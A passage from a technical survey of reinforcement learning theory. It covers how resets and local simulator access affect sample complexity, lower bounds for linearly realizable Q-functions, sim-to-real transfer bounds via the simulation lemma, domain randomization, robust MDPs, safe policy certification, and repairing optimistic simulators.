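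In a table, repeated visits provide these extra draws. When no photograph appears twice, an online learner never gets a second draw, which is called the double-sampling problem. Online algorithms often avoid it by assuming Bellman completeness, which requires the learner's class of candidate Q-functions to contain the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from each candidate. This condition is demanding, and adding candidates to a class can break it.

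### A linear optimal Q-function is not enough

Instead of assuming a linear MDP, one can assume only that the optimal Q-function is linear in the known features, so that Q⋆_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩. The d numbers in θ then determine an optimal policy, but the number of samples needed is not always polynomial in d and H. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that, in the worst case, even a learner with a generative model needs on the order of min(e^(cd), 2^H) queries, for some constant c.

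Their proof hides one good action among exponentially many. Each action has its own direction in feature space, and any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The same secret action is best wherever the learner still has a meaningful choice, and θ points partly along its direction. Taking the secret action gives a reward and ends the game, while any other action leads one step deeper. The secret action's advantage is at least 1/4 at the first step but shrinks roughly geometrically with each step. By the last step, where the other actions give random rewards, those rewards depend so weakly on the secret action that detecting this dependence takes exponentially many queries. Searching for the secret action by trying them all also takes exponentially many queries.

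The bound is a concern only for large problems. With the constants in the proof, the exponential in d is e^((d−1)/128), which allows two actions with 100 features and about 2,450 with 1,000. With 5,000 features and 50 steps, the bound reaches about 10¹⁵.

Robots rarely have exponentially many actions, but the difficulty persists with far fewer. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that once the number of actions reaches the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, the lower bound on queries is exponential in that quantity. For a fixed number of actions, their algorithm TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries if the transitions are deterministic, or if V⋆ is linear instead of Q⋆. They left open the case of a linear Q⋆ with random transitions and few actions. TensorPlan also queries the simulator at every state it reaches during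 deployment, so a robot would need an exact simulator running while it acts.

The same work shows a disadvantage of resetting only to visited states. Suppose V⋆ and Q⋆ are both linear at every state, including states no policy can reach. A learner that receives the full list of states and features in advance needs polynomially many queries, but one that sees a state's features only on reaching it can need exponentially many. Weisz and colleagues attribute the difference to knowing which states are reachable, and they note that in robotics the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape.

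### Two conditions that help, and core-sets

One remedy is to assume that in every state, the best action beats all others by at least a gap Δ. Weisz and colleagues report that Wang and co-authors (2021) adapted the hidden-action construction so that the gap stays constant while the later steps become exponentially unlikely to be reached. Even with the gap, an online learner therefore needs exponentially many episodes. A learner that can save states avoids this obstacle, as in the example with 80 tries. According to Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li and co-authors (2021) obtained a polynomial bound with local access under a linear Q⋆ and a gap. For this class of problems, resets provably reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial.

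The gap Δ stops errors from building up. The learner can work backwards from the last step, and if its estimates for later steps are accurate to within half the gap, it picks the best actions at those steps. The returns it observes are then unbiased samples of Q⋆, which is linear. Without a gap, the learner sometimes picks slightly worse actions, so the returns come from a policy whose Q-function may not be linear, and regression can magnify the resulting error at each earlier step. This argument is again less useful when states vary continuously, because Δ is then usually close to zero.

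Yin et al. (2022) instead assume that every policy's Q-function is linear, and they need no gap. Linear MDPs have this property, as do some other problems.

Both algorithms use a core-set, a short list of visited state-action pairs whose features cover the directions the learner has encountered so far. In the setting of Yin and co-authors, the learner resets the simulator to each pair in the core-set, runs its current policy from there several times and fits a linear Q-function to the average returns. Whenever a run reaches a pair whose uncertainty φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is large, the learner adds that pair to the core-set and starts fitting again. Here Λ is now the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the core-set.

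The list stays short for the same reason that an optimistic learner in a linear MDP rarely encounters feature vectors it is highly uncertain about. With an uncertainty threshold of 1/4, each addition multiplies the determinant of Λ by at least 1.25, but n additions can't raise it above (1 + n/d)^d. So n is at most about 11d, or roughly 110 pairs for d = 10, however many states there are. A core-set can therefore replace a G-optimal design when the learner can't list the feature vectors in advance.

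### Beyond linear functions

This kind of core-set has to cover fixed features, which neural networks don't have. Instead of linearity, Mhammedi and colleagues assume that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate Q-functions that contains Q⋆, and that the MDP has low coverability. The coverability coefficient C is the smallest number for which, at each step, some fixed distribution gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. C is at most SA in a block MDP with S hidden states and at most dA in a low-rank MDP of rank d.

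Their algorithm SimGolf keeps all candidates that agree with the data so far. In each round it takes the candidate that promises the highest value from the start, runs the corresponding policy for one episode, and then returns to each of the H visited pairs to draw many fresh next states. It discards candidates whose values differ too much from the averages of those draws. The total is about

H⁵C² · log|𝒬| / ε⁴ samples.

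The exponent of 1/ε is 4 because the number of rounds grows like 1/ε², and the number of draws per pair must grow in proportion to keep the accumulated noise small.

For low-rank MDPs, this does not reduce the number of samples. With d = A = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹³, while Opt-AC needs about 10¹² online, both before logarithmic factors. SimGolf is more general, since it needs neither Bellman completeness nor a low-rank model.

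Resets help mainly with the exogenous block MDP, whose hidden state has a part that the learner controls and a part that changes by itself, such as people walking past behind the puck. The second part can take infinitely many values and be correlated over time, but it doesn't affect the reward. Earlier online algorithms for this problem required either that the controlled part move deterministically or that the observation split into the two parts. With local access, SimGolf solves the general problem with about H⁵S³A³ · log|Φ| / ε⁴ samples, where Φ is a class of candidate rules for inferring the controlled part from the image. Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that online learners can't match SimGolf under its two assumptions, so the advantage of resets is less certain here than for a linear Q⋆ with a gap.

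SimGolf is computationally inefficient because it searches the whole class for the most optimistic candidate. The second algorithm, RVFS, needs only convex optimization over a class of value functions. It builds a core-set of state-action pairs by running its current policy from pairs already in the set. At each state it reaches, it checks whether the value functions that still fit the data give different predictions about what comes next. If they do, it adds the pair to the core-set and refits the value functions for later steps before continuing. At the end, it trains an ordinary policy to imitate the one it has learned, so deployment requires no simulator.

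This efficiency requires stronger assumptions. Coverability must hold for each transition, so the probability of reaching any next state from any state and action must be at most C_push times that next state's probability under the fixed distribution. The learner also needs either a gap, with V⋆ and the optimal policy in its classes, or classes that contain the value functions of all policies and their one-step improvements. The bound is C_push⁸H²³A/ε¹³, or about 10⁴⁵ samples when C_push = A = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, so it shows little beyond the fact that a polynomial number of samples is enough.

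A variant of RVFS handles exogenous block MDPs without requiring the gap if the background noise is only weakly correlated over time. It rounds its value estimates to a randomly shifted grid, so small differences caused by the background rarely change the chosen action. The correlation condition is restrictive because the bound contains the eighth power of the condition's constant, which is 1,000 if one of 1,000 equally likely backgrounds appears and stays for the whole episode.

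### Competing only with a class of policies

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that resets help much less when the learner has no candidate value functions and wants the best policy in a class Π, such as all settings of a network's weights. They construct problems with a coverability coefficient of 2 in which the learner needs a number of samples exponential in H, even with a generative model.

The construction is a combination lock that shows a fresh image at every step. After the first action, the learner can return to the start and try the other one, but it can't tell which of the two resulting images shows the good state, from which the lock can still be opened, without guessing the whole remaining sequence. Choosing images directly is no better, because images of the failed state outnumber those of the good state by a factor of 2^H. SimGolf doesn't contradict this, because a class of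 Q-functions containing the right one for every such lock would be so large that even its logarithm would be exponential in H.

Another form of access gives the learner a reset distribution, which samples varied states from which it can start episodes. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming uses this distribution to learn a policy one step at a time, from the last step to the first. The algorithm needs polynomially many samples if Π is policy-complete, meaning that for each policy in Π and each step, Π also contains a policy that acts optimally at that step if the first policy is followed afterwards.

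Without that condition, a reset distribution can be useless. In a second lock by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, every action sequence has an average reward of 1/2 after a reset. The reset lands in a good state with probability 1/4, in a decoy with probability 1/4 and in a failed state otherwise. The right sequence always gives a reward of 1 from a good state, never from a decoy, and half the time from a failed state. Reversing only its last action swaps the rewards from the good state and the decoy, which leaves the average unchanged. Any sequence with an earlier mistake ends in the failed state, where the average reward is also 1/2.

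If the learner can also return to individual states, this lock becomes easy to solve. By trying the last action repeatedly from one image, the learner can see whether it gives a reward always, never or half the time, and then work backwards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for block MDPs that combines both kinds of reset. The algorithm builds a small tabular MDP from sampled images, in which every policy in Π has nearly its true value, and picks the best policy there. It needs only polynomially many samples for any class Π, provided that the reset distribution covers every transition well.

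*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) proves that with a reset distribution alone, the number of samples can still grow exponentially in H, even if Π contains an optimal policy and the distribution covers the states reached by every policy. Earlier work had left this question open. If the distribution covers every transition, the exponent falls to the order of √H. The matching algorithm uses importance sampling to learn √H steps at a time, so errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. With two actions, a coverage constant of 2 and 100 steps, the main factor in its sample complexity is 4²⁰, or about 10¹², compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for importance sampling over the whole episode.

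The table shows how the number of samples grows with H when the coverage constants are small.

| Access | Any class Π | Π contains an optimal policy | Π is policy-complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Local simulator or generative model | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Reset distribution | exponential | exponential, or exponential in √H if it covers every transition | polynomial |
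| Reset distribution and local simulator | polynomial in block MDPs if it covers every transition | same as for any class | polynomial |

Local access does have one advantage over online learning here. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* defines the spanning capacity of a policy class as the largest coverability coefficient the class can have in any MDP. With local access, a learner can succeed with a number of samples polynomial in the spanning capacity, whereas online learners can need more than any polynomial. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the spanning capacity is exponentially large for many classes of interest, including linear policies.

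### Gains in deep reinforcement learning

Yin and colleagues tested a simple version of local planning with neural networks. Some episodes begin at the ordinary start, and the others begin at a saved state that the network is especially uncertain about, judged for example by how rarely the learner has seen similar states. In Deep Sea, a grid where the learner must move right 50 times in a row, random actions succeed with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Three of the four learners tested there got essentially no reward online within 300,000 queries, and all four did much better with resets. In a pole swing-up task, resets made little difference to two of three learners when rewards were frequent but helped both when rewards were rare.

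They also ran one learner on four Atari games that are hard to explore. The table gives final scores averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals, for the version of the learner that measures uncertainty by approximate visit counts.

| Game | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,421 ± 870 | 6,235 ± 861 |
| PrivateEye | 88,258 ± 15,909 | 100,645 ± 62 |
| Venture | 1,793 ± 37 | 1,803 ± 50 |
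| Pitfall | −1.3 ± 0.9 | 0 ± 0 |

The average score clearly improves only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it rises above the human average of 4,753. In PrivateEye, the runs mainly became far more consistent. Venture has more frequent rewards, and the learner failed at Pitfall with or without resets. So resets seem to help most when rewards are rare and the learner can find them by going a little further than it has already been.

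### Whose samples do resets save?

In all these experiments the simulator was the task itself, and the theorems assume this too. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* that researchers often fail to make clear whether the simulator is the task or a proxy for it. An experimenter can return a simulator to a chosen state because they control the program, but nobody controls a deployed system in that way. A person can put a puck back by hand, but this takes time and restores the state only roughly. SimGolf needs many draws from exactly the same state, including anything happening in the background.

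When the simulator has the wrong friction, resets only help the learner find the best policy for that friction with fewer simulated samples. None of these theorems bounds the real sample budget T or the loss when the policy moves to the real robot.

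## When is it enough to deploy the policy that is best in the simulator?

Direct transfer means deploying the simulator's best policy in the real environment without further training, so it needs no real samples (T = 0). If the simulator is inaccurate, small errors at every step can add up to a large loss. A standard bound on that loss, the simulation lemma, goes back to papers that Wagenmaker and colleagues date to between 1999 and 2003.

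### The simulation lemma

Take one fixed policy π and compare its value in the two environments, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Let a be the action that π takes in state s at step h. Subtracting the simulated Bellman equation from the real one gives

V_real,h(s) − V_sim,h(s) = Σ_s′ [P_real(s′ | s, a) − P_sim(s′ | s, a)] · V_sim,h+1(s′) + Σ_s′ P_real(s′ | s, a) · [V_real,h+1(s′) − V_sim,h+1(s′)]

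The first sum is the error from this step alone. The remaining value V_sim,h+1 lies between 0 and H, and two distributions within total-variation distance ε_sim can't disagree about its average by more than H · ε_sim. The second sum averages the same difference one step later. Each step therefore adds at most H · ε_sim, and over H steps

|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ H²ε_sim for every policy π.

Now let π_sim be the best policy in the simulator and π⋆ the best one in reality. The loss from deploying π_sim splits into three brackets:

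V_real(π⋆) − V_real(π_sim) = [V_real(π⋆) − V_sim(π⋆)] + [V_sim(π⋆) − V_sim(π_sim)] + [V_sim(π_sim) − V_real(π_sim)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π_sim is optimal in the simulator. Each outer bracket compares one policy across the two environments, so it is at most H²ε_sim. The loss is therefore at most 2H²ε_sim. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets with a different bound on the outer two.

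With H = 20 and ε_sim = 0.001, the loss is at most 2 · 400 · 0.001 = 0.8, out of a possible total reward of 20.

A more careful count lowers this bound slightly, to 0.38, because only H − h rewards remain after step h and so H(H−1)/2 can replace H² in each comparison. The bound can't drop much further, as an example shows. Suppose a robot carries a cup for 20 steps along one of two routes and earns 1 for each step on which it still holds the cup. In the simulator, both routes carry a 0.1% risk of dropping the cup at each step. In reality, one route has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.2%. The simulator's drop probabilities are off by only 0.001, but the routes are equally good in the simulator, and a robot that takes the riskier one loses about 0.375 in expected reward.

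In discounted problems, the classical bound for one policy is γε_sim/(1−γ)². This exceeds the largest possible value once ε_sim is above roughly 1−γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, call the original bound quite loose for this reason and prove the tightest possible version. For small errors, though, the worst-case loss does grow with the square of the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training the simulator differently, since a sharper analysis would improve the bound little.

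### A real sample budget of zero

By the lemma, the learner needs no real samples if ε ≥ 2H²ε_sim. For example, with 100 states, 4 actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.8, the bound SAH³/ε² for learning without a simulator is 5 million real episodes, whereas a learner with a simulator accurate to ε_sim = 0.001 needs none.

However, this condition is strict. To guarantee a loss below 1% of the maximum total reward, ε_sim must be at most 0.005/H, which is 1 in 4,000 for a 20-step task and 1 in 200,000 for a 1,000-step task. When ε is far below ε_sim, direct transfer can fail badly. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that adding random actions to the transferred policy may not fix this without exponentially many real episodes.

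### Why the bound is often pessimistic

The puck simulator from the beginning, which gives a shove from Start a success rate of 0.95 instead of 0.5, has ε_sim = 0.45. The lemma's bound is then 2 · 9 · 0.45 = 8.1, for a task whose total reward is at most 1. The actual loss is 0.32, and the three brackets show where it comes from:

(0.82 − 0.91) + (0.91 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 0.50) = −0.09 − 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.32

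The simulator overestimates the value of both policies, so part of the error cancels. The lemma instead assumes that the simulator underestimates the value of the policy that is best in the real environment and overestimates the value of the one that is best in the simulator. The lemma also uses the largest error at every step, whereas the derivation needs only the average error along the paths of the two policies.

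Total variation also makes the bound pessimistic, because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a deterministic physics engine places the puck a tenth of a millimetre from where it really stops, the two distributions have no outcome in common and ε_sim is 1. The lemma then gives no guarantee, even if a tenth of a millimetre makes no difference to the task. For robots with continuous positions, total variation almost always seems to be the wrong measure of simulator error.

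The lemma is optimistic in other respects, because it covers only errors in the transition probabilities. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) lists other sources of error: differences in perception, motors that respond late, simulated actions that are coarser than real ones, and rewards that don't account for cases the designer never encountered in simulation.

### Why nobody knows the simulator error

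To use the lemma, an engineer has to know ε_sim, and measuring it takes real data from every state and action. If a shove from one state succeeds half the time, estimating its success rate with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 real shoves from that state.

Running π_sim in reality and comparing the result with the simulator's prediction takes far fewer real episodes. In the example with H = 20, estimating the value of π_sim to within 0.8 takes on the order of H²/ε² = 625 episodes. Da and colleagues call this difference in one policy's performance the "sim-to-real gap". It is the third bracket, and a large gap is a clear warning.

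A small gap doesn't prove that the policy is good. Suppose a different puck simulator has the shove right but gives a tap from Short a success rate of 0.4 instead of 0.9. In this simulator, tapping first is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42 and the shove is worth 0.5, so the robot shoves. Real shoves would confirm the predicted 0.5 however many times the robot tried them, but it would still lose 0.32 compared with tapping first. The error is in the first bracket and concerns the tapping policy, which nobody has tried.

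### Training on many simulators

If the engineer can't tell which friction is right, they can train on many. Domain randomization draws new values for the friction, masses or lighting in each simulated episode and looks for a single policy that does well on average. For the puck, suppose the shove succeeds with probability 0.95 in half the simulated episodes and 0.5 in the other half. Shoving first is worth 0.725 on average and tapping first is worth 0.865, so the trained policy taps first, which is also optimal in reality.

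*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the loss of such a policy in the real environment. The paper assumes that the simulator is a set of M MDPs, one of which is exactly the real environment, and that training finds the policy with the best average value over the set. This policy's actions may depend on the whole history of the episode so far.

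For the first step of their proof, suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M environments. Its average loss is then at most C. The trained policy has the best average value, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy loses at most MC in any single environment, including the real one.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If any two environments differ noticeably at some state and action, a policy can visit those places first, rule out the wrong candidates, and then act optimally. The loss then grows only like log³H. If some environments are nearly identical, the policy has to learn while it acts, as a low-regret algorithm does, and the bound becomes

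D · √(M³H · log(MH)), up to a constant,

where D is the diameter, the largest expected time needed to get from one state to another. Without memory, a policy can't work out which environment it is in, and its loss can be proportional to H.

These results need no real training data, but the policy does much of its learning during deployment. It spends part of its real episode identifying which environment it is in, so the loss per step becomes small only if the episode is long. With M = 10, D = 5 and a constant of 1, the second bound is below the trivial bound H only for episodes longer than about 380,000 steps. The diameter assumption also rules out irreversible mistakes, such as a puck falling off the table. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that the loss can be of order H when recovery is impossible.

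Parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the simulator sets used in practice are infinite. For these sets, the theorem divides the main term by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. If one draw in a thousand is close enough, that term is a thousand times larger. If no parameter setting resembles the real system, the case Wagenmaker and colleagues consider, the theorem gives no guarantee.

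In *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback*, Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott (2019) study a different kind of variation. Their simulators and the real world share deterministic hidden dynamics but differ in rewards and in what the learner observes, such as the same puck under new lighting. All environments come from one probability distribution. The learner trains on about H⁴A/ε² simulators, ignoring logarithmic factors, and learns how the right action depends on the distribution of observations. In the real world, it collects observations without rewards, estimates their distribution and uses the matching policy.

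So "without feedback" doesn't mean without real samples. The number of real episodes is about

(H²√A/ε)^(2 + k/α),

where k is the number of coordinates in an observation and α measures how smoothly the observation densities vary. With H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 million episodes if the densities are infinitely smooth and 8 billion if k/α = 1. Camera images have thousands of coordinates, so they would need extremely smooth densities. The guarantee is also an average over possible real worlds. If the total reward is at most 1, an average loss of 0.1 still allows the policy to fail completely in one world out of ten.

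### Planning for the worst case

Robust MDPs replace the average with the worst case. The engineer chooses a set of transition probabilities around the simulator's, and the learner looks for the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. To keep the computation manageable, the set usually lets each state-action pair go wrong separately, which gives a robust Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in the set of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

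If the real environment lies in the set, the robust policy does at least as well in reality as its worst-case value, but it may still be far from optimal. In the puck example, suppose the set contains every environment within total-variation distance 0.45 of the simulator at every state-action pair, which is just enough to include reality. The worst-case probabilities then reduce the chance of success at both steps, whichever push comes first. If the robot shoves first, the puck reaches Target with probability 0.5 and stays there with probability 0.55, so the worst-case value is 0.275. If it taps first, the puck reaches Short with probability 0.55 and the second tap succeeds with probability 0.45, so the worst-case value is 0.2475. The robust policy therefore shoves and loses the same 0.32 as direct transfer. If the engineer instead doubts only the shove from Start, the worst-case values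 are 0.5 for shoving first and 0.82 for tapping first, so the robust policy taps first.

In general, if the set has total-variation radius σ and contains the real environment, the robust policy loses at most 2H²σ. When σ = ε_sim, this equals the bound for direct transfer, so robust planning guarantees a minimum level of performance but does not improve the guarantee of near-optimality.

The number of simulated samples needed to find the robust policy depends on the set. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) determine this number for total variation sets in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. A learner with a generative model of the simulator needs as many samples as in the ordinary problem when the set is small, and fewer when it is larger. With a set of radius σ, the adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability σ at every step. Good and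 bad states therefore differ in value by at most about 1/σ, and this narrower range takes fewer samples to estimate.

The chi-squared divergence measures squared relative changes in the probabilities, so the adversary can't use transitions that have zero probability in the simulator. With uncertainty sets defined by this divergence, the robust problem can be much harder than the ordinary one.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest result for sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the simulator. This result depends on p, the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator. The table uses S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, with p = 0.1 for the KL rows, and omits constants and logarithms.

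| Set around the simulator | Order of the number of simulated samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary problem) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 40 million |
| Total variation, σ above 1−γ | SA/((1−γ)²σε²) | 8 million for σ = 0.5 |
| Chi-squared, σ = 1 | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 400 million |
| KL, σ up to (1−γ)² | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 40 million |
| KL, σ between 1 and log(1/p) | SAe^σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 1.1 billion for σ = 1 |
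| KL, σ above log(1/p) | SA/p | 4,000 |

Lower bounds match all these rates, though the proofs require a smaller ε than in the example. For KL sets of intermediate size, the upper and lower bounds still differ, but by at most a factor of about 3 when p is at least 1−γ.

The drop in the last row happens because, once σ reaches log(1/p), the set allows the worst possible next state to occur every time. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, and the learner only has to see each possible next state once. Below that threshold, rare events greatly increase the number of samples needed. With p = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the lower bound of Wang and colleagues rises to 40 billion samples.

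None of this affects the number of real samples needed, as long as the samples come from a simulator. Choosing the set is harder in practice, because the engineer has to know how wrong the simulator might be, and that information is still missing.

### Certifying safety with real data

An engineer may care more about whether a new policy is safe than whether it is near-optimal. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a safety guarantee that holds however inaccurate the simulator is. Its method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy is already running in the real environment. Each action can incur a cost, and a policy is safe if its expected total discounted cost stays below a fixed limit.

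Dejavu takes a new candidate policy from the simulator and tests it on real trajectories collected with the old policy. At each step, it divides the candidate's probability of each action so far by the old policy's, then multiplies the step's cost by the product of these ratios. On average, these reweighted costs equal the candidate's expected real cost, even though the candidate has never been run on the real system. Dejavu computes an upper confidence limit on this expected cost and deploys the candidate once the limit is low enough. The limit stays valid however often the engineer checks it.

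Dejavu covers an unlimited series of updates by dividing a total failure probability α into shares of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including a 2.5% allowance for an unsafe starting policy.

A poor simulator can't invalidate this guarantee, but it can increase the amount of real data the test needs. The number of real trajectories needed grows roughly with the variance of the reweighted costs divided by the square of the candidate's safety margin. Tangri and Calliess bound that margin with a version of the simulation lemma that averages the simulator's error over the states and actions the candidate visits in simulation. The variance grows quickly if the candidate differs much from the old policy. If the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the old policy to take each of 20 actions, the weight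 on the last cost is about 3,300. Dejavu therefore trains candidates to stay close to the policy they replace.

The theorem also requires a known upper limit on these weights, independent trajectories and real dynamics that don't change. Its guarantee doesn't cover reward, so a system that rejects every candidate also meets it.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators. The "real" environments were also simulated, and Dejavu could take up to 10 million steps in them on two benchmarks and 1 million on the third. It met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. One of these, SPiDR, uses no real data and penalizes candidate policies for visiting states where the predictions of randomized simulators differ, but its penalty had to be tuned for each environment.

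## When does an inaccurate simulator reduce the number of real samples needed?

When the simulator's best policy isn't good enough, the learner has to collect real samples. Even a simulator with only one error may not reduce the number needed if the learner doesn't know where the error is.

### A hidden gate

Jiang illustrates the problem with a robot on a grid. A wall with a single gate separates the robot from the reward, and an episode ends when the robot hits the wall or reaches the reward. The robot can't tell where the gate is, so it has to try the sections of the wall one by one, and the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of states. A simulator that is correct except that the gate is closed is wrong about only one state-action pair. But it is useless to the learner, because no policy reaches the reward in it and it would look the same wherever the real gate was.

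The formal proof uses a bandit problem with A actions, each leading to its own state. One of these states gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others give it with probability 1/2. In the simulator, the probability is 1/2 in every state. The simulator is wrong at only one state-action pair, by ε in total variation, but the learner still needs on the order of A/ε² real episodes to find the best action. So no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a number of real episodes that is polynomial in the number of wrong pairs, H and 1/ε alone.

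### All or nothing in the worst case

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case, limiting the size of the simulator's errors helps no more than limiting their number. In their construction, an episode starts in one of S states. At each step the learner stays there with probability 1 − 1/H and otherwise moves permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step or to one with no reward. In the simulator, the two destinations are equally likely whatever the learner does. In reality, each starting state has one action, unknown to the learner, that raises the probability of moving to the rewarding state by only 48ε/H² at each step.

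This tiny difference adds up, because the learner has many chances to move to the good state, which then gives reward at every step until the end. For H = 10, a learner that never picks the secret actions loses about 17ε. The simulator can't help the learner find these actions, because all actions behave the same way in it. There are A^S possible real environments, and the simulator is the same for all of them.

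The theorem covers ε up to 1/48 and any limit on the simulator error of at least 48ε/H². Within that limit, there is always a pair of environments for which a learner with fewer than about H³SA/ε² real transitions is on average at least ε below the optimum. H³SA/ε² is also the rate for learning without a simulator when the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The constant in the proof is only about 1/74,000, so the theorem is more informative about how the number of samples grows than about its size.

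Direct transfer, on the other hand, needs no real samples if ε_sim is at most ε/(2H²), by the bound of 2H²ε_sim on its loss that Wagenmaker and colleagues also use. The two thresholds are comparable. Both assume rewards of up to 1 per step and use the same definition of total variation. They differ by a factor of 96. For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, they look like this:

| Known limit on the simulator error | Real samples needed in the worst case |
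|---|---|
| up to 0.00005 | none |
| between 0.00005 and 0.0048 | not settled by these two results |
| 0.0048 or more | as many as without a simulator, up to a constant |

The sharper version of the simulation lemma, with H(H−1)/2 in place of H², reduces the factor to about 43. So, roughly speaking, if a learner knows only an upper limit on ε_sim, the simulator either replaces the real samples entirely or, in the worst case, saves at most a constant factor. A simulator with an error above 0.0048 may still help, but the learner needs to know more about the errors than their maximum size.

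*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) shows a similar threshold in a different problem, where a learner trains on a family of environments and must then solve a new member of the family faster than it could from scratch. The total reward is at most 1, and the learner has to come within 1/4 of the best linear policy. If the transition probabilities in the family differ by much less than 1/H, a policy that is good in one environment is good in all. If they differ by an amount of order 1/H, training can take at least on the order of min(A^H, 2^d) queries, where d is the number of features. This holds even if the learner has a generative model of every environment, each environment is easy to solve on its own, and a single policy is optimal from the initial state in all of them. The environments are trees with A^H paths, and small differences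 in the transition probabilities along these paths are enough to hide the one that is good in every environment.

If rewards are rescaled to at most 1 per step, the tolerance of 1/4 becomes H/4 and ε/H² becomes 1/(4H), so the threshold has the same order as that of Qu and colleagues. The exponential number of queries is needed in the training environments. Learning the new environment from scratch takes only about A·H^k queries, for a fixed k of at least 3. If the training environments are simulators and the new one is real, the theorem therefore bounds how many simulated samples are needed to save real ones, not how many real samples are needed to solve the real problem. Malik and colleagues also prove that training is efficient when the shared policy is near-optimal from every state, not just from the start. That proof requires deterministic transitions that are identical in all the environments,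 so it doesn't apply to a simulator with the wrong friction.

### Repairing an optimistic simulator

The simulator with the closed gate is useless because it gives the learner nothing to try. Showing an open gate in the wrong place would not alone make it useful. The robot would go there, hit the wall and discover the error, but after correcting it, the learner would again have a simulator with no open gate. It could have tried a random spot on the wall without any simulator.

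Jiang therefore requires the simulator to be always optimistic. This means that if the real transition probabilities replace the simulated ones for any set of wrong pairs, the best value in the resulting simulator is still at least V⋆_real. As long as errors remain, the learner then has a policy to try whose simulated value is at least V⋆_real.

The puck simulator in which a shove from Start succeeds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.5 meets this condition. Jiang gives each step its own states, so the simulator is wrong about two state-action pairs, a shove at step 1 and a shove at step 2. The best simulated value is 0.95 with neither pair repaired or only step 2 repaired, 0.91 with only step 1 repaired, and 0.82, the real optimum, with both repaired. The simulator in which a tap from Short succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9 fails the condition because its best value is 0.5, which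 is below the real optimum.

Jiang's repair algorithm uses the simulator as follows:

1. Compute the policy that is best in the current simulator.
2. Run it in the real environment on the order of 1/ε² times. If its average reward is no more than 0.7ε below the simulated value, return it.
3. Otherwise, keep running the same policy and record the next state after every state-action pair, until some pair has on the order of H⁴/ε² records, multiplied by the number of wrong pairs.
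4. Replace that pair's simulated transition probabilities with the recorded frequencies, and go back to the start.

For the puck and ε = 0.05, the robot begins by shoving, since the simulated success rate is 0.95. The shove succeeds only half the time, so the learner corrects the simulator's model of the shove at step 1. Tapping first now has the highest simulated value, 0.91, but the robot gets 0.82 when it tries this. This policy is already optimal, but the learner can't confirm that while the simulated value is higher than the real one. The robot continues until the learner has enough records of the shove at step 2 to correct that as well. The simulated and real values then agree, and the learner returns the policy.

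The algorithm doesn't waste many episodes, because a policy can only disappoint by visiting wrong pairs. Pairs with an error below ε/(10H²) can't account for the disappointment, so the policy must meet larger errors that the learner hasn't yet repaired, at least ε/10 times per episode on average. Let X be the number of pairs whose error exceeds ε/(10H²). The total is then about

X · (X + log(1/δ)) · H⁴/ε³ real episodes,

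with no dependence on the number of states or actions. One factor X counts the pairs to repair. The other appears because the recorded frequencies have to give the right average for the value function of every partly repaired simulator, and there are up to 2^X of these. They don't have to be accurate in total variation, which would require a number of records proportional to S.

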